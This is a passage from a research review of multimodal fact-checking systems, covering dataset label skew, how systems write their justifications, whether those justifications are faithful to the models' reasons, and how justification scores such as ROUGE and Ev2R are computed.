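| Verdict | Training (793 claims) | Development (152 claims) | Test (352 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 95.3% | 92.8% | 78.1% |
| Supported | 1.6% | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Not enough evidence | 2.3% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The main cause is that fact-checkers choose claims that look misleading. The French and German datasets have the same problem, with about 87% and 76% of their claims labelled false.

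A system that always answered "refuted" would therefore be right on 78.1% of AVerImaTeC's test claims. When Cao, Ding and colleagues gave four baseline systems the evidence that humans had collected, their accuracy was 82%, 78%, 64% and 55%. Only the first, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better than always answering "refuted". It also correctly labelled 92% of the supported claims, so it was not simply refuting everything. The second correctly labelled only 47% of them.

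The competition's main score offers some protection, because a correct verdict earns credit only if the system also retrieved good enough evidence. But the score doesn't measure whether the evidence affected the verdict, so a model that refutes every recycled flood photo could still score well if its search found the right pages.

The skew also complicates the figures for agreement between annotators. Researchers usually report a statistic called kappa,

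$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of claims on which annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Cao, Ding and colleagues report a kappa of 0.742 using a version that treats the four labels as equally likely, so $p_e$ is 0.25. This works out to agreement on about 81% of claims. Another version estimates chance from how often annotators actually used each label. Since they nearly always chose "refuted", chance agreement is high, and kappa falls to 0.450. The annotators may well have been careful, but a sample with so few difficult alternatives can't show it very clearly.

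For justifications, the shortage of verdicts other than "refuted" may matter even more. The training set has more than 750 refuted claims but only about 13 supported ones and about 18 without enough evidence, so a model trained on it gets many examples of debunking and very few of writing about uncertainty. In the competition, the highest score on claims without enough evidence was 0.14 out of 1, while the top two teams scored 0.57 on refuted claims. The test set has only about 21 claims without enough evidence, so the exact scores on them mean little, but every team did badly.

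### Plenty of text, few records of the model's reasons

Public chatbots now explain images to anyone who asks, whether or not researchers have a good way to test the explanations. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Gizmodo, describes an altered photo from a White House dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly identified the photo as authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. Someone who asked only Grok would not have known that the other chatbots disagreed.

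The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) also got misinformation from several chatbots when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had written about them. In the later cases, the fact-checking article that would be missing according to the survey did exist, but chatbots still got the answer wrong. Neither report shows how often chatbots make such mistakes in ordinary use, but both show that the text Akhtar and colleagues described as scarce in 2023 no longer is.

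Records of why a model, rather than a human fact-checker, reached its verdict are still scarce. MOCHEG and RW-Post contain journalists' reasons, and AVerImaTeC contains its annotators' reasons. A model wrote the French and German justifications, but only to support verdicts that journalists had already reached. A VLM trained on the Harris example could learn to mention the gala and her mother's death even if something else had determined its label.

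There was a hint of this gap in the text-only work. Atanasova and colleagues found that a classifier trained on only the sentences that best matched the human summary did slightly worse than one trained on the whole discussion (a macro-F1 of 0.300 against 0.313). When they trained a single model to choose sentences and predict verdicts, the sentences it chose were also slightly less like the human summary. They suggest that the sentences people would give as reasons may not be quite the ones a classifier needs. The differences are small, so this is only a possibility.

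Another complication is that current models may answer from what they learned in training rather than from the retrieved pages. Two teams in the AVerImaTeC competition, including the winner, had a model generate each question and its answer in one step, and Cao, Deng and colleagues could not tell which source the answers came from. They therefore compared the winning system's scores on claims from before and after January 2025, when the training data for its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ended. If the system had relied mainly on memory of old claims, its score should have fallen on the newer ones. It rose from 0.53 to 0.73, perhaps because evidence about recent events is easier to find. But only 22 test claims were new enough to count, and an average over them doesn't show whether the model used the cited page for any particular answer.

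## How do current systems write their reasons?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything written before it. A reason can therefore influence the verdict only if the system writes it first, and even then it may not. If the verdict comes first, the same hidden computation may still produce both the verdict and the reason.

### Explaining a verdict that already exists

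The baseline system for the AVerImaTeC competition keeps its steps separate, which makes it easy to follow. As Cao, Deng and colleagues describe it, one model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, does four jobs in turn:

1. The question generator writes five questions about the claim. Its prompt includes questions that annotators wrote for the three training claims with the most similar wording.
2. The answer generator picks a method for each question. For a visual detail, it inspects the image. For most other questions, it runs a keyword search over the saved web pages, takes the 30 best matches and writes an answer from them.
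3. The verifier reads the answers and chooses a verdict.
4. The justification generator explains that verdict, using the questions and answers.

For the flood post, the answers might be that the photo was online in 2019 and that the shop on the sign is in city B. The justification generator can turn these into two clear sentences. But it receives the verifier's verdict without any record of how the verifier reached it. If the verifier had refuted the post only because the photo showed a flood, the generator would receive the same answers and verdict, and could write the same two sentences.

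The design does make some mistakes easy to find. The verifier can use only the claim, what it learned in training, and the questions and answers, which anyone can read. If the answer generator misreads the shop sign, the wrong name appears in an answer, and a fact-checker can trace the error to that step.

Most changes teams made for the 2026 competition improved the evidence. A keyword search for "flooded street" can miss a page that says the river burst its banks, so most teams added a model that compares passages by meaning, usually after a keyword search had narrowed the candidates. One team, REVEAL, had a model write imaginary snippets of evidence and then searched for real passages that resembled them. Better retrieval gives the justification more to cite but doesn't show which piece of evidence decided the verdict.

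The baseline writes all five questions at once. HUMANE, the winning team, and REVEAL let each new question depend on earlier answers, so a system that has found the photo on a 2019 page can then ask which city flooded that year. Cao, Deng and colleagues point out that no team compared this method with asking every question at the start.

Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues (2026) built another system, which writes questions but passes the retrieved passages straight to the verdict step without answering them. They gave the verdict and justification steps only text as evidence, partly to save computing time. The justification can repeat what a news page says about the flood photo, but the system has no retrieved picture to compare with the one in the post.

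### Verdict first, reasons second, in one reply

The teams in second and third place did without a separate justification step. The runner-up, which Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Take It All*, describe, writes a single question per claim and runs every search method instead of letting a model choose one. It passes up to ten pieces of evidence to a VLM, which replies with a verdict followed by a short justification that cites the evidence by number. Because the verdict comes first, no word of the justification can have affected it. (A model that reasons before it replies may have settled on its reasons earlier, but the justification is not a transcript of that reasoning.)

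The numbered citations help a reader check the evidence, but they don't cover everything that influences the verdict. The prompt also lists possible grounds for a verdict, such as "out-of-context", which Upravitelev and colleagues took from the labels in the training data. When they removed the grounds for refuting a claim, accuracy on the 152 development claims fell from 71.1% to 66.5%. That is a net change of about seven claims, so it could be noise. If the effect is real, the list changed some verdicts, and a justification that cites only evidence would omit the list's influence.

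A second comparison in the same paper kept the evidence fixed and replaced only the model that gives the verdict. A tuned version of the open model Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters correctly labelled one of the four supported claims. An untuned version with 2 billion parameters got all four right, but it also chose "supported" more often in general. Four claims are very few, but the results show that the same evidence can lead to different verdicts. To explain why one model accepted a claim that the other rejected, a justification would have to include how the model weighed the evidence, which a list of citations leaves out.

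The same experiments tested the system without its question-answering step, in which a VLM answers the question for each retrieved image. Removing this step cut the average time per claim from 475 to 301 seconds. Cao, Deng and colleagues describe the loss in performance as small, which is fair for the competition's main score, but plain accuracy fell from 71.1% to 65.8%. The answers also give a fact-checker something to inspect between the evidence and the verdict, a benefit that neither score measures.

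*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) keeps the answers but gets everything from one request to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, at an average cost of $0.013 per claim. The model writes up to ten questions, each with an answer and a source number. It then rates its agreement with each of the four possible verdicts from 1 to 5, picks one, and writes the justification. The answers come before the verdict here, so they could have influenced it, but the justification still comes last. Neither this paper nor the runner-up's compares its order with one that puts the justification first, though the experiment would be cheap.

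In their system, a justification can also depend on evidence the model can't check. For each image in a claim, the system runs a reverse image search and gives the model the text of up to nine of the pages it finds. The prompt includes a note that a similar picture appeared on each page, but not the picture itself, because too many images might confuse the model. Suppose the search matches the flood photo with a picture of a different flooded street. The model could write that the photo was already online in 2019, and that might be its actual reason for choosing "refuted". The justification would then be faithful, but its main fact would rest on a match the model couldn't verify.

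### Training a model to name the mismatch

Other researchers train a VLM to produce verdicts and reasons together. Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024) did this for out-of-context images in *SNIFFER*. They started with InstructBLIP, an open VLM in which a small network connects an image encoder to a language model, and fine-tuned only that network.

The first round of training taught the model to use names. Only 27% of InstructBLIP's news photo descriptions that mentioned people gave a specific name, and the rest used words like "man" or "woman". Such words help little when a false caption swaps one politician for another, so Qi and colleagues trained the model to reproduce the captions of news photos.

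The second round needed example reasons, which the NewsCLIPpings pairs lack, so the researchers had GPT-4 write them. For each false pair, GPT-4 received the false caption, the photo's original caption and a machine-written description of the photo. It had to name the most likely mismatch "as if it could see the image", although it received only text. This produced 35,536 explanations. The researchers added an equal number of genuine pairs, all with the same sentence saying that the image is used correctly. SNIFFER thus learned many ways to explain what is wrong with a pair but almost nothing about explaining why a genuine pair is correct.

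For the flood post, GPT-4 would get the caption "City A this week", the original caption "City B, 2019" and a description such as "a flooded street with shops". It would write that the caption names city A while the image shows city B. This is true, but GPT-4 learned the city from the original caption, which SNIFFER won't have when it checks a new post. Such examples teach SNIFFER to recognise a landmark or famous face if the photo contains one, but to name a city without grounds if the photo contains only water and an ordinary shop front.

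SNIFFER first runs what Qi and colleagues call an internal check on a new post. The model receives the photo, the caption and the names of any people or things that a Google image-recognition service detects. It gives its verdict first and then fills in a template with the mismatched element, what the caption says and what the image shows. In the external check, the language model reads the caption and the text of pages from a reverse image search, and decides whether the pages support the caption. Finally, the language model receives the caption and both results, and produces one verdict and an explanation.

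One test caption placed the politician Nick Clegg in Oldham with two Liberal Democrat colleagues. SNIFFER's internal check identified the person in the photo as Tim Henman, the former tennis player. Its external check found pages about the funeral of another player, Elena Baltacha. The final explanation gave both reasons and correctly concluded that the photo came from somewhere else. The final step receives both results as input, so it is well placed to report that they disagreed with the caption. But because it gets the internal check's written reason and not the photo, it can't determine what caused that check's result.

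Adding the external check raised SNIFFER's accuracy across the whole test set only from 88.2% to 88.4%, although a reader of this explanation would probably assume that the web pages made a large difference. The share of false pairs it caught rose from 84.9% to 86.9%, but the share of genuine pairs it accepted fell from 94.0% to 91.8%. Fewer than 60% of the pairs had any web evidence. For a given post, the pages may have changed the verdict or only supplied the second half of the explanation, and the explanation can read the same way in both cases.

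Qi and colleagues argue that SNIFFER learned to find real mismatches instead of just fitting the labels, because after training it named the mismatched element correctly much more often. They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with GPT-4's explanation, the kind of text SNIFFER had learned to imitate. The result shows that SNIFFER got better at naming mismatches, but not that those mismatches determined its verdicts, because a model could use one cue to predict the label and another to name the mismatch.

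### Making the text agree with the label

*MEVER* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) produces the verdict and the explanation in parallel. It mostly checks written claims against evidence that combines text with images, such as a chart and its caption. After the system retrieves the evidence, a classifier combines it with the claim and outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts. Without receiving the verdict, a language model called T5 writes the explanation from the claim, the evidence text and vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the images.

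With nothing to connect the branches, the classifier could output "refuted" while T5 explained why the claim was true. Zhang and colleagues deal with this during training, where the system tries to minimise a combined loss, a number that grows as its output gets worse:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Ver}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Exp}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Reg}}$$

The verification term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Ver}}$ penalises wrong verdicts. The explanation term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Exp}}$ penalises T5 for giving a low probability to the next token of the reference explanation. The consistency term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Reg}}$ links the branches, and it works on the scores behind the text. At every position, T5 gives each token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would fit there. MEVER averages these scores over the whole explanation and feeds the averages to a small classifier,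 which predicts a verdict from them. If $\hat{y}$ is the set of probabilities from the main classifier, $\hat{y}_e$ the set from the explanation's scores, and $y$ the correct label, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Reg}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}\,\|\,\hat{y}_e) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}_e\,\|\,\hat{y}) - \sum_k y_k \log \hat{y}_{e,k}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the main classifier gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 and "supported" 0.1, while the explanation's scores give 0.6 and 0.4. The two KL parts add up to about 0.54, which training reduces by bringing the two sets of probabilities closer together. The last part adds 0.51 if "refuted" is correct, which pushes the explanation's scores towards the correct label. When the main classifier is wrong, the KL parts work against the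 last part by pushing the explanation's scores towards the wrong label.

This is a reasonable way to stop a system from contradicting itself, and Zhang and colleagues report that removing the consistency term made the explanations worse. But agreement between a text and a label doesn't show that the text caused the label. If MEVER refuted every recycled flood photo and always wrote that the photo was old, the two branches would agree and the KL parts would be zero, even if the photo's age didn't affect the verdict. The text and label can agree because both depend on the same cue, or because such texts and labels usually appeared together in training.

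Averaging weakens the link further because it discards word order. "The photo shows city B, not city A" and "The photo shows city A, not city B" use the same words, so their average scores could be very similar, even though one sentence refutes the flood post and the other supports it. The term can therefore encourage wording typical of refutations regardless of what the explanation means.

The images matter more in some tasks than in others. MEVER refuted one claim about a chart in an AI paper by writing that one model's line was higher than another's, which anyone with the chart can check. On MOCHEG, removing all the images lowered the macro-F1 of the verdicts from 49.7 to 46.2. Zhang and colleagues measured the explanations by their overlap with the reference texts, which fell only from 23.4 to 22.9 on a 100-point scale. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but an explanation can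 evidently look much like the reference without any information from the images.

The same experiments suggest that writing reasons after the verdict is risky. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose a label and then explain it. They attribute its weak explanations partly to its wrong labels, because the model defended whatever label it was given. They didn't isolate this effect by giving GPT-4o the correct labels, but one would expect it when a model is told to justify a given answer.

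### Explaining a classifier that cannot write

Many image-text classifiers produce only a label. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) built a separate explainer for such classifiers, leaving the classifiers' trained weights unchanged. They tried four classifiers on three tasks: deciding whether a meme is offensive (Hateful Memes), deciding whether a photo supports a sentence (e-SNLI-VE), and answering questions about a photo (VQA-X). None of the tasks was fact-checking, but a classifier that labels photos and captions has the same basic structure.

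In such a classifier, an encoder turns the image and words into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a few final layers turn the hidden state into a label. CAuSE uses a small network to convert the hidden state into the format that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, accepts as its first token. GPT-2 then writes a label and a reason. For a question about whether a photo showed a storm, it wrote "yes because it is black and white".

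At each position, GPT-2 gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as T5 does in MEVER. CAuSE adds up the scores over all positions and uses another small network to turn the totals into a list of numbers as long as the original hidden state. A second classifier, with the same structure as the original's final layers, predicts a label from this list. If the label matches the original classifier's, the scores must have carried enough information about the hidden state to recover that label.

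Two classifiers can give the same label for different reasons, so Bandyopadhyay and colleagues match labels and also swap activations, the numbers that pass between a network's neurons. Suppose the first input is the flood post and the second is a photo with an accurate caption. CAuSE runs the flood post through the original's final layers and records the activations of a random 20% of the neurons. It then runs the accurate pair and overwrites those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. This might flip the output from "supported" to "refuted". CAuSE makes the same swap at the matching neurons of the second classifier, and training pushes the two outputs to change in the same way.

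In an illustration with made-up numbers, the original classifier gives one label a probability of 0.56 after the swap, while the second classifier gives it only 0.36. The swap has affected them differently, and the loss penalises the difference. The full loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAuSE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\phi} + \mathcal{L}_{TS} + \mathcal{L}_{IIT} + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{match}}$$

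Here $\mathcal{L}_{\phi}$ trains GPT-2 to reproduce example explanations, $\mathcal{L}_{TS}$ makes the second classifier's output match the original's, $\mathcal{L}_{IIT}$ does the same after a swap, and $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{match}}$ makes the two classifiers' weights more similar. After training, writing an explanation requires only the projection and GPT-2.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also offer a proof that a perfectly trained explainer is a "causal abstraction" of the classifier, which roughly means that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. They prove a key step, that the explainer would reproduce the hidden state exactly, for a simplified case with two neurons. Real training only approximates this. The swaps also take place in the final layers, after the encoder has mixed the photo with the words, so they can't show whether the water, the sign or the caption determined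 the hidden state.

### What the CCMR score measures

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues devised a score called Counterfactual Consistency via Multimodal Representation (CCMR) to test the explainer. For each test input, they find the most similar input that the classifier labels differently. They then adjust the test input's hidden state until the classifier switches to that label, and give the adjusted state to the explainer. CCMR is the F1 score of the explainer's labels against the classifier's new ones.

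Some adjusted hidden states are so unusual that the explainer produces no usable label. The composite score accounts for this by taking the harmonic mean of CCMR and $g$, the percentage of cases with a usable output:

$$\text{composite CCMR} = \frac{2 \times \mathrm{CCMR} \times g}{\mathrm{CCMR} + g}$$

The table compares an explainer trained only on explanations and label matching with the full version, which adds the swaps and the weight matching. Scores go up to 100, and higher is better.

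| Classifier | Hateful Memes | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 10.5 → 52.7 | 41.3 → 76.2 | 58.8 → 60.4 |
| VisualBERT | 40.7 → 51.5 | 68.9 → 63.8 | 9.9 → 40.2 |
| FLAVA | 45.2 → 25.1 | 67.6 → 68.5 | 29.0 → 44.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 65.6 → 66.0 | 69.6 → 80.8 | 8.3 → 28.7 |

The full version did better in 10 of the 12 cases, sometimes by a wide margin. All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences such as 65.6 versus 66.0 mean little. Some of the large gains came mainly because the full version produced a usable label more often. With CLIP+MFB on Hateful Memes, CCMR fell from 67.9 to 55.4, but the share of usable outputs rose from 5.7% to 50.1%.

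These results support the conclusion that the explainer tracks the classifier's labels better, even when someone tampers with the hidden state. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take them as evidence that the explanations are faithful, but two facts about the design make it doubtful that the written reasons are the classifier's reasons.

The first concerns where the wording comes from. GPT-2 learned to write reasons from human explanations on e-SNLI-VE and VQA-X, and from explanations written by GPT-4o on Hateful Memes. Training used only examples that the classifier had labelled correctly, which avoids teaching GPT-2 to justify a label the classifier hadn't chosen. But a person and a classifier can agree on a label for different reasons. If the classifier were the network that told doctors from nurses by their hairstyles, and the human explanations mentioned white coats, the loss would not reward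 GPT-2 for mentioning hair.

The second is that the label comes from the summed token scores, not from the sentence. A reader sees only the token chosen at each position, but the second classifier uses the totals for the entire vocabulary, including words GPT-2 never wrote. Those unseen scores could carry information about the hidden state that the sentence doesn't show. The paper's text is slightly ambiguous because it refers to a label predicted by the language model, but its step-by-step algorithm takes the label from the second classifier. Reading the label directly from the sentence would still test only the "yes" in "yes because it is black and white", not the reason that follows.

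In one of the paper's examples, VisualBERT labelled a meme that relied on an antisemitic stereotype "offensive". CAuSE gave the same label but explained that the meme stereotyped Muslims. The version trained only on example explanations wrote the same sentence, so in this case the three extra parts of the loss did not change what a reader would see. The classifier may have confused the two groups, in which case the explanation is faithful, or GPT-2 may have repeated a phrase that was common in its training texts. CCMR can't distinguish these possibilities.

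Bandyopadhyay and colleagues ran one test of the explanations' wording. They used LIME, a method that estimates which words and image regions influenced a classifier, and asked an LLM judge which explanation best matched LIME's output and the classifier's label. A score of 1 is average relative to the alternatives. With VisualBERT, full CAuSE scored 1.08 on Hateful Memes, 1.15 on e-SNLI-VE and 1.01 on VQA-X, compared with 0.98, 0.96 and 0.87 for the version trained only on explanations. This is better evidence of faithfulness than CCMR because it compares the stated reasons with a separate estimate of what influenced the classifier. But full CAuSE's advantage is modest, and it depends on both LIME and the judge being right.

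In the storm example, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have answered "yes" because the photo was black and white. If so, the explanation exposed a shortcut that a more natural sentence about clouds would have hidden. The paper doesn't report the classifier's answer for a colour version of the photo, so this remains a guess.

CAuSE would also need many explanations before it could work on fact-checks, and it would have to be retrained for every classifier and dataset. Its training sets had about 6,000 to 9,000 examples, whereas AVerImaTeC's has 793.

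### How the designs compare

| System | When it writes the reasons | What the writing step receives | What connects the reasons to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVerImaTeC baseline | After the verdict, in a separate step | The verdict, questions and answers | An instruction to explain the verdict |
| Upravitelev and colleagues; Ullrich and Drchal | Just after the verdict, in the same reply | The claim, the evidence and the reply so far | The same model writes both |
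| SNIFFER | Just after the verdict, then again in a final step | The photo and caption at first, then the results of both checks | Training examples that pair verdicts with reasons |
| MEVER | In parallel with the verdict | The claim, evidence text and image vectors | A loss that rewards agreement |
| CAuSE | Separately, for a frozen classifier | The classifier's hidden state | Losses that match labels and the effects of swaps |

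CAuSE gives the model that writes its explanations the most direct access to what the classifier computed, and the AVerImaTeC baseline gives the least. But access alone doesn't make an explanation faithful. In CAuSE, GPT-2 receives the classifier's entire hidden state but still learns to write from explanations by people or GPT-4o. Similarly, SNIFFER learns from GPT-4 and MEVER from reference explanations. None of these systems is rewarded in training for naming the detail that led to the verdict.

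## What do current scores for justifications measure?

Researchers usually score a justification by comparing it with a human-written text or with the evidence. The simplest scores count matching words, and newer ones use a language model to compare meanings.

### Matching words and matching meanings

Cao, Ding and colleagues scored the justifications of their first AVerImaTeC baselines with ROUGE-1, a measure from 2004 that is also common for summaries. It counts the single words that a system's text shares with a reference justification. If a word $w$ appears $c(w)$ times in the system's text and $r(w)$ times in the reference, then

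$$P = \frac{\sum_w \min(c(w), r(w))}{\sum_w c(w)}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_w \min(c(w), r(w))}{\sum_w r(w)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the system's words that match the reference, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's words that the system reproduced.

Suppose the flood post appeared in 2026 and the reference is "The photo was already online in 2019, and the shop sign in it belongs to a shop in city B." This has 20 words. Here are three possible justifications of 16 words each:

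| Justification | Matching words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The photo was online in 2019, and the sign belongs to a shop in city B. | 16 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The photo was online in 2026, and the sign belongs to a shop in city B. | 15 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| A news site published this picture seven years ago, so it cannot show a current flood. | 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

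Changing the year invalidates the argument from the date, because a photo that was online in 2026 could well show this week's flood. Yet the mistake lowers the score by only 0.06, and it would lower it less in a longer text. The justification about the news site is correct and sufficient to refute the post, but it scores 0.11 because the only words it shares with the reference are "a" and "it".

Length also affects the scores. Cao, Ding and colleagues found that their models wrote much more than the human annotators, so they had a language model cut each justification to one or two sentences. This makes the comparison fairer, but it adds another rewriting step between the verdict and the scored text.

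Embedding similarity depends less on exact wording. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score for two lists $u$ and $v$ is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

"Picture" and "photo" now count as similar, which raises the score of the justification about the news site. But two texts about the same photo, shop and city also count as similar even when one gives the wrong year.

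Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, give some idea of how little this score can vary. Their system rewrites a fact-check's explanation for readers with different profiles, and they used embeddings to measure how much the versions differed. For one claim about carbon dioxide, one version had a single short line after the verdict, while another ran to two paragraphs and discussed the limits of the evidence. Yet for the median claim, the average similarity between versions was about 0.92. They were measuring variety, not errors, but a single wrong digit would probably change the similarity less than differences like these.

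### Counting facts with a judge

An LLM judge can compare two texts fact by fact. Ev2R, a method from 2024, does this in both directions:

1. The judge goes through the facts in the system's text and decides whether the reference supports each one.
2. It goes through the facts in the reference and decides whether the system's text supports each one.
3. It counts the supported facts on each side. The share of reference facts that the system's text covers is the recall.

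The flood reference contains two facts, the date and the location of the shop. A justification with both gets a recall of 1, and the one with the wrong year gets 0.5, so the error now halves the score. The justification about the news site also gets 0.5, because it leaves out the shop. Recall alone therefore gives a false text and an incomplete one the same score. Precision, the share of the justification's facts that appear in the reference, would distinguish them.

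This assumes that the judge compares dates carefully. Cao, Ding and colleagues published the prompt they used for scoring evidence, and one of its worked examples looks like a mistake. It treats the statement that Prince Philip wore a uniform on 14 January 2003 as support for the statement that a photo was taken on 20 January 2003. A judge that learns from this example could overlook wrong dates, which matter when checking an old photo. Under the same prompt, the judge must also treat "no answer could be found" as contradicting any specific answer. A system that correctly dated a photo the annotators couldn't date would therefore lose credit.

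Cao, Ding and colleagues tried both measures on justifications that their baselines generated from human-collected evidence. The baseline built on Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.50 with ROUGE-1 and 0.78 with Ev2R, and one that used Qwen models scored 0.44 and 0.68. The researchers call the Ev2R scores more reasonable. They may be right, since ROUGE-1 clearly penalises good paraphrases, but higher scores aren't evidence of a better measure. They left a comparison with human judgments of justifications to future work.

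### Scores in the 2026 competition

For the 2026 AVerImaTeC competition, Cao, Deng and colleagues replaced ROUGE-1 with Ev2R and used the open model Gemma 3 as the judge. In the table below, a claim counts towards a team's overall score only if its system chose the right verdict and scored 0.3 or higher for evidence, and the overall score is the proportion of claims that pass both tests. ADA-AGGR is the team of Upravitelev and colleagues, and AIC CTU is the team of Ullrich and Drchal.

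| Team | Evidence score | Justification score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.5358 | 0.5557 | 0.5455 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.4629 | 0.4331 | 0.5369 |
| AIC CTU | 0.3251 | 0.3043 | 0.3466 |
| XxP | 0.2703 | 0.1980 | 0.2557 |
| REVEAL | 0.2771 | 0.1348 | 0.2358 |
| fv | 0.1626 | 0.1306 | 0.1591 |
| Baseline | 0.1707 | 0.1322 | 0.1136 |

All six teams beat the baseline overall, but fv's justifications scored slightly lower than the baseline's.

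Ranking the seven systems by justification score gives the same order as ranking them by evidence score, except that XxP and REVEAL swap places. A low justification score may therefore reflect a failed search rather than a poor explanation of what the system found. In the 2025 experiments, Cao, Ding and colleagues built this link into the score by giving a justification zero whenever its evidence fell below the threshold. One version of their Gemini baseline had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.11 when it did its own search and 0.50 when it received the human-collected evidence. Cao, Deng and colleagues do not say whether they applied the same rule in 2026.

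The top two teams' overall scores differ by only about three claims out of 352, but their justification scores differ by 0.12. HUMANE may have scored higher because it explained its verdicts better, or because ADA-AGGR's prompt asked for a short justification, which has less room for the facts in the reference. The score doesn't show which of these explains the gap, or whether a reader would have preferred the longer text.

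### How well the automatic score matches people

Cao, Deng and colleagues also checked their automatic scoring against human ratings, but only for evidence. Members of five competing teams rated retrieved evidence from 0 to 5 on coverage (how much of the reference evidence it captured) and on relevance to the claim. Two teams rated each sample, giving 250 ratings in all.

Annotators often disagreed about the evidence, and the automatic score matched their ratings even less closely than they matched each other. For coverage, the annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.499 with each other and 0.310 with the automatic score. For relevance, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.319.

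The automatic score did worst on evidence from the winning team, HUMANE, where its correlation with human coverage ratings was only 0.06. The annotators' ratings still had a correlation of 0.483 with each other. HUMANE submitted only text, whereas some of the reference evidence included the claim's image. Annotators often saw no need to repeat an image already in the claim, but Cao, Deng and colleagues suspect that the automatic score penalised HUMANE for leaving it out.

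The human ratings broadly matched the teams' ranking, with one exception near the top. People rated the coverage of AIC CTU's evidence 3.84 on average and ADA-AGGR's 3.5, but the automatic evidence score put ADA-AGGR well ahead. The samples may not be typical of either team, because the organisers chose them to cover the full range of automatic scores. Still, it would be unwise to read much into moderate differences between teams.

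None of this tests the justification scores. The paper's appendices break down the evidence check by team and by score, but they don't compare justification scores with human ratings. In the 2025 paper, one person rated 20 of the dataset's human-written justifications and gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5. That is modest evidence that the references are good, but it doesn't show that Ev2R compares other texts with them correctly.

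The figure of 0.310 may not apply to justifications either. In 2025, Cao, Ding and colleagues found that scores from the same general method had a correlation of 0.705 with human ratings for questions, but only 0.332 for evidence. (For the check on questions, two of the researchers rated only 20 claims.) Justifications might be easier to score than evidence because they are short and mostly text, or harder because there are many good ways to explain a verdict.

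### Scoring with a rubric, with and without images

Other researchers give the judge a rubric instead of a reference justification. In G-Eval (2023), the judge rates a text on a given criterion, using a scale and a list of steps. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues used this method with GPT-4o to score the justifications in their French and German datasets. Their criteria were correctness (whether the verdict and evidence are accurate), coherence (whether the reasoning is consistent) and completeness (whether the justification covers the necessary evidence and steps).

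They also tested whether visual evidence improves justifications. For each of 200 claims per language, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL wrote one justification from text alone and one from text, images and video frames. The table gives the average scores out of 100, with the text-only score first.

| Model and language | Coherence | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, French | 87.31 → 88.15 | 96.64 → 97.07 | 89.26 → 89.86 |
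| Gemini, German | 88.25 → 88.21 | 95.38 → 96.97 | 90.02 → 90.76 |
| Qwen, French | 87.70 → 86.73 | 96.39 → 95.34 | 90.18 → 88.10 |
| Qwen, German | 87.23 → 85.76 | 96.42 → 94.40 | 90.69 → 88.03 |

With visual evidence, Gemini's scores changed by −0.04 to +1.59 points, and all of Qwen's fell, by 0.97 to 2.66 points. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues conclude that Gemini is better at combining images with text. That is plausible, but the changes are small. The text-only version also lacked the written items describing multimedia evidence, so some of the difference may come from the missing text rather than the images.

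The images probably really did add little, because both models received the correct verdict and evidence from a finished fact-check. A journalist had often already described what mattered about a picture, and a statement such as "an expert traced the photo to 2019" could remain in the text-only version under expert testimony. A model could then write a good justification without seeing the photo.

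An average over all claims can also hide a large benefit for a few of them. In the French dataset, 9% of the claims are image claims. If images raised the score by 10 points on those claims and did not change it on the others, the average would rise by 0.9 points, which is close to Gemini's gain in coherence on the French claims.

A third possibility is that the score doesn't measure how well a justification uses the images. Correctness was already above 95 without them, so there was little room for improvement. The correctness criterion also covers the verdict, which the models received in advance. Qwen's lower scores show that the judge responded to some difference, but that could have been clumsier writing caused by a longer, more complicated input.

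These results can't show whether the scores measure how well a model uses the image. Separate scores for image claims would help, as would scores for justifications written with the wrong images. If those justifications scored as well as ones written with the right images, the scores would be no use for this purpose.

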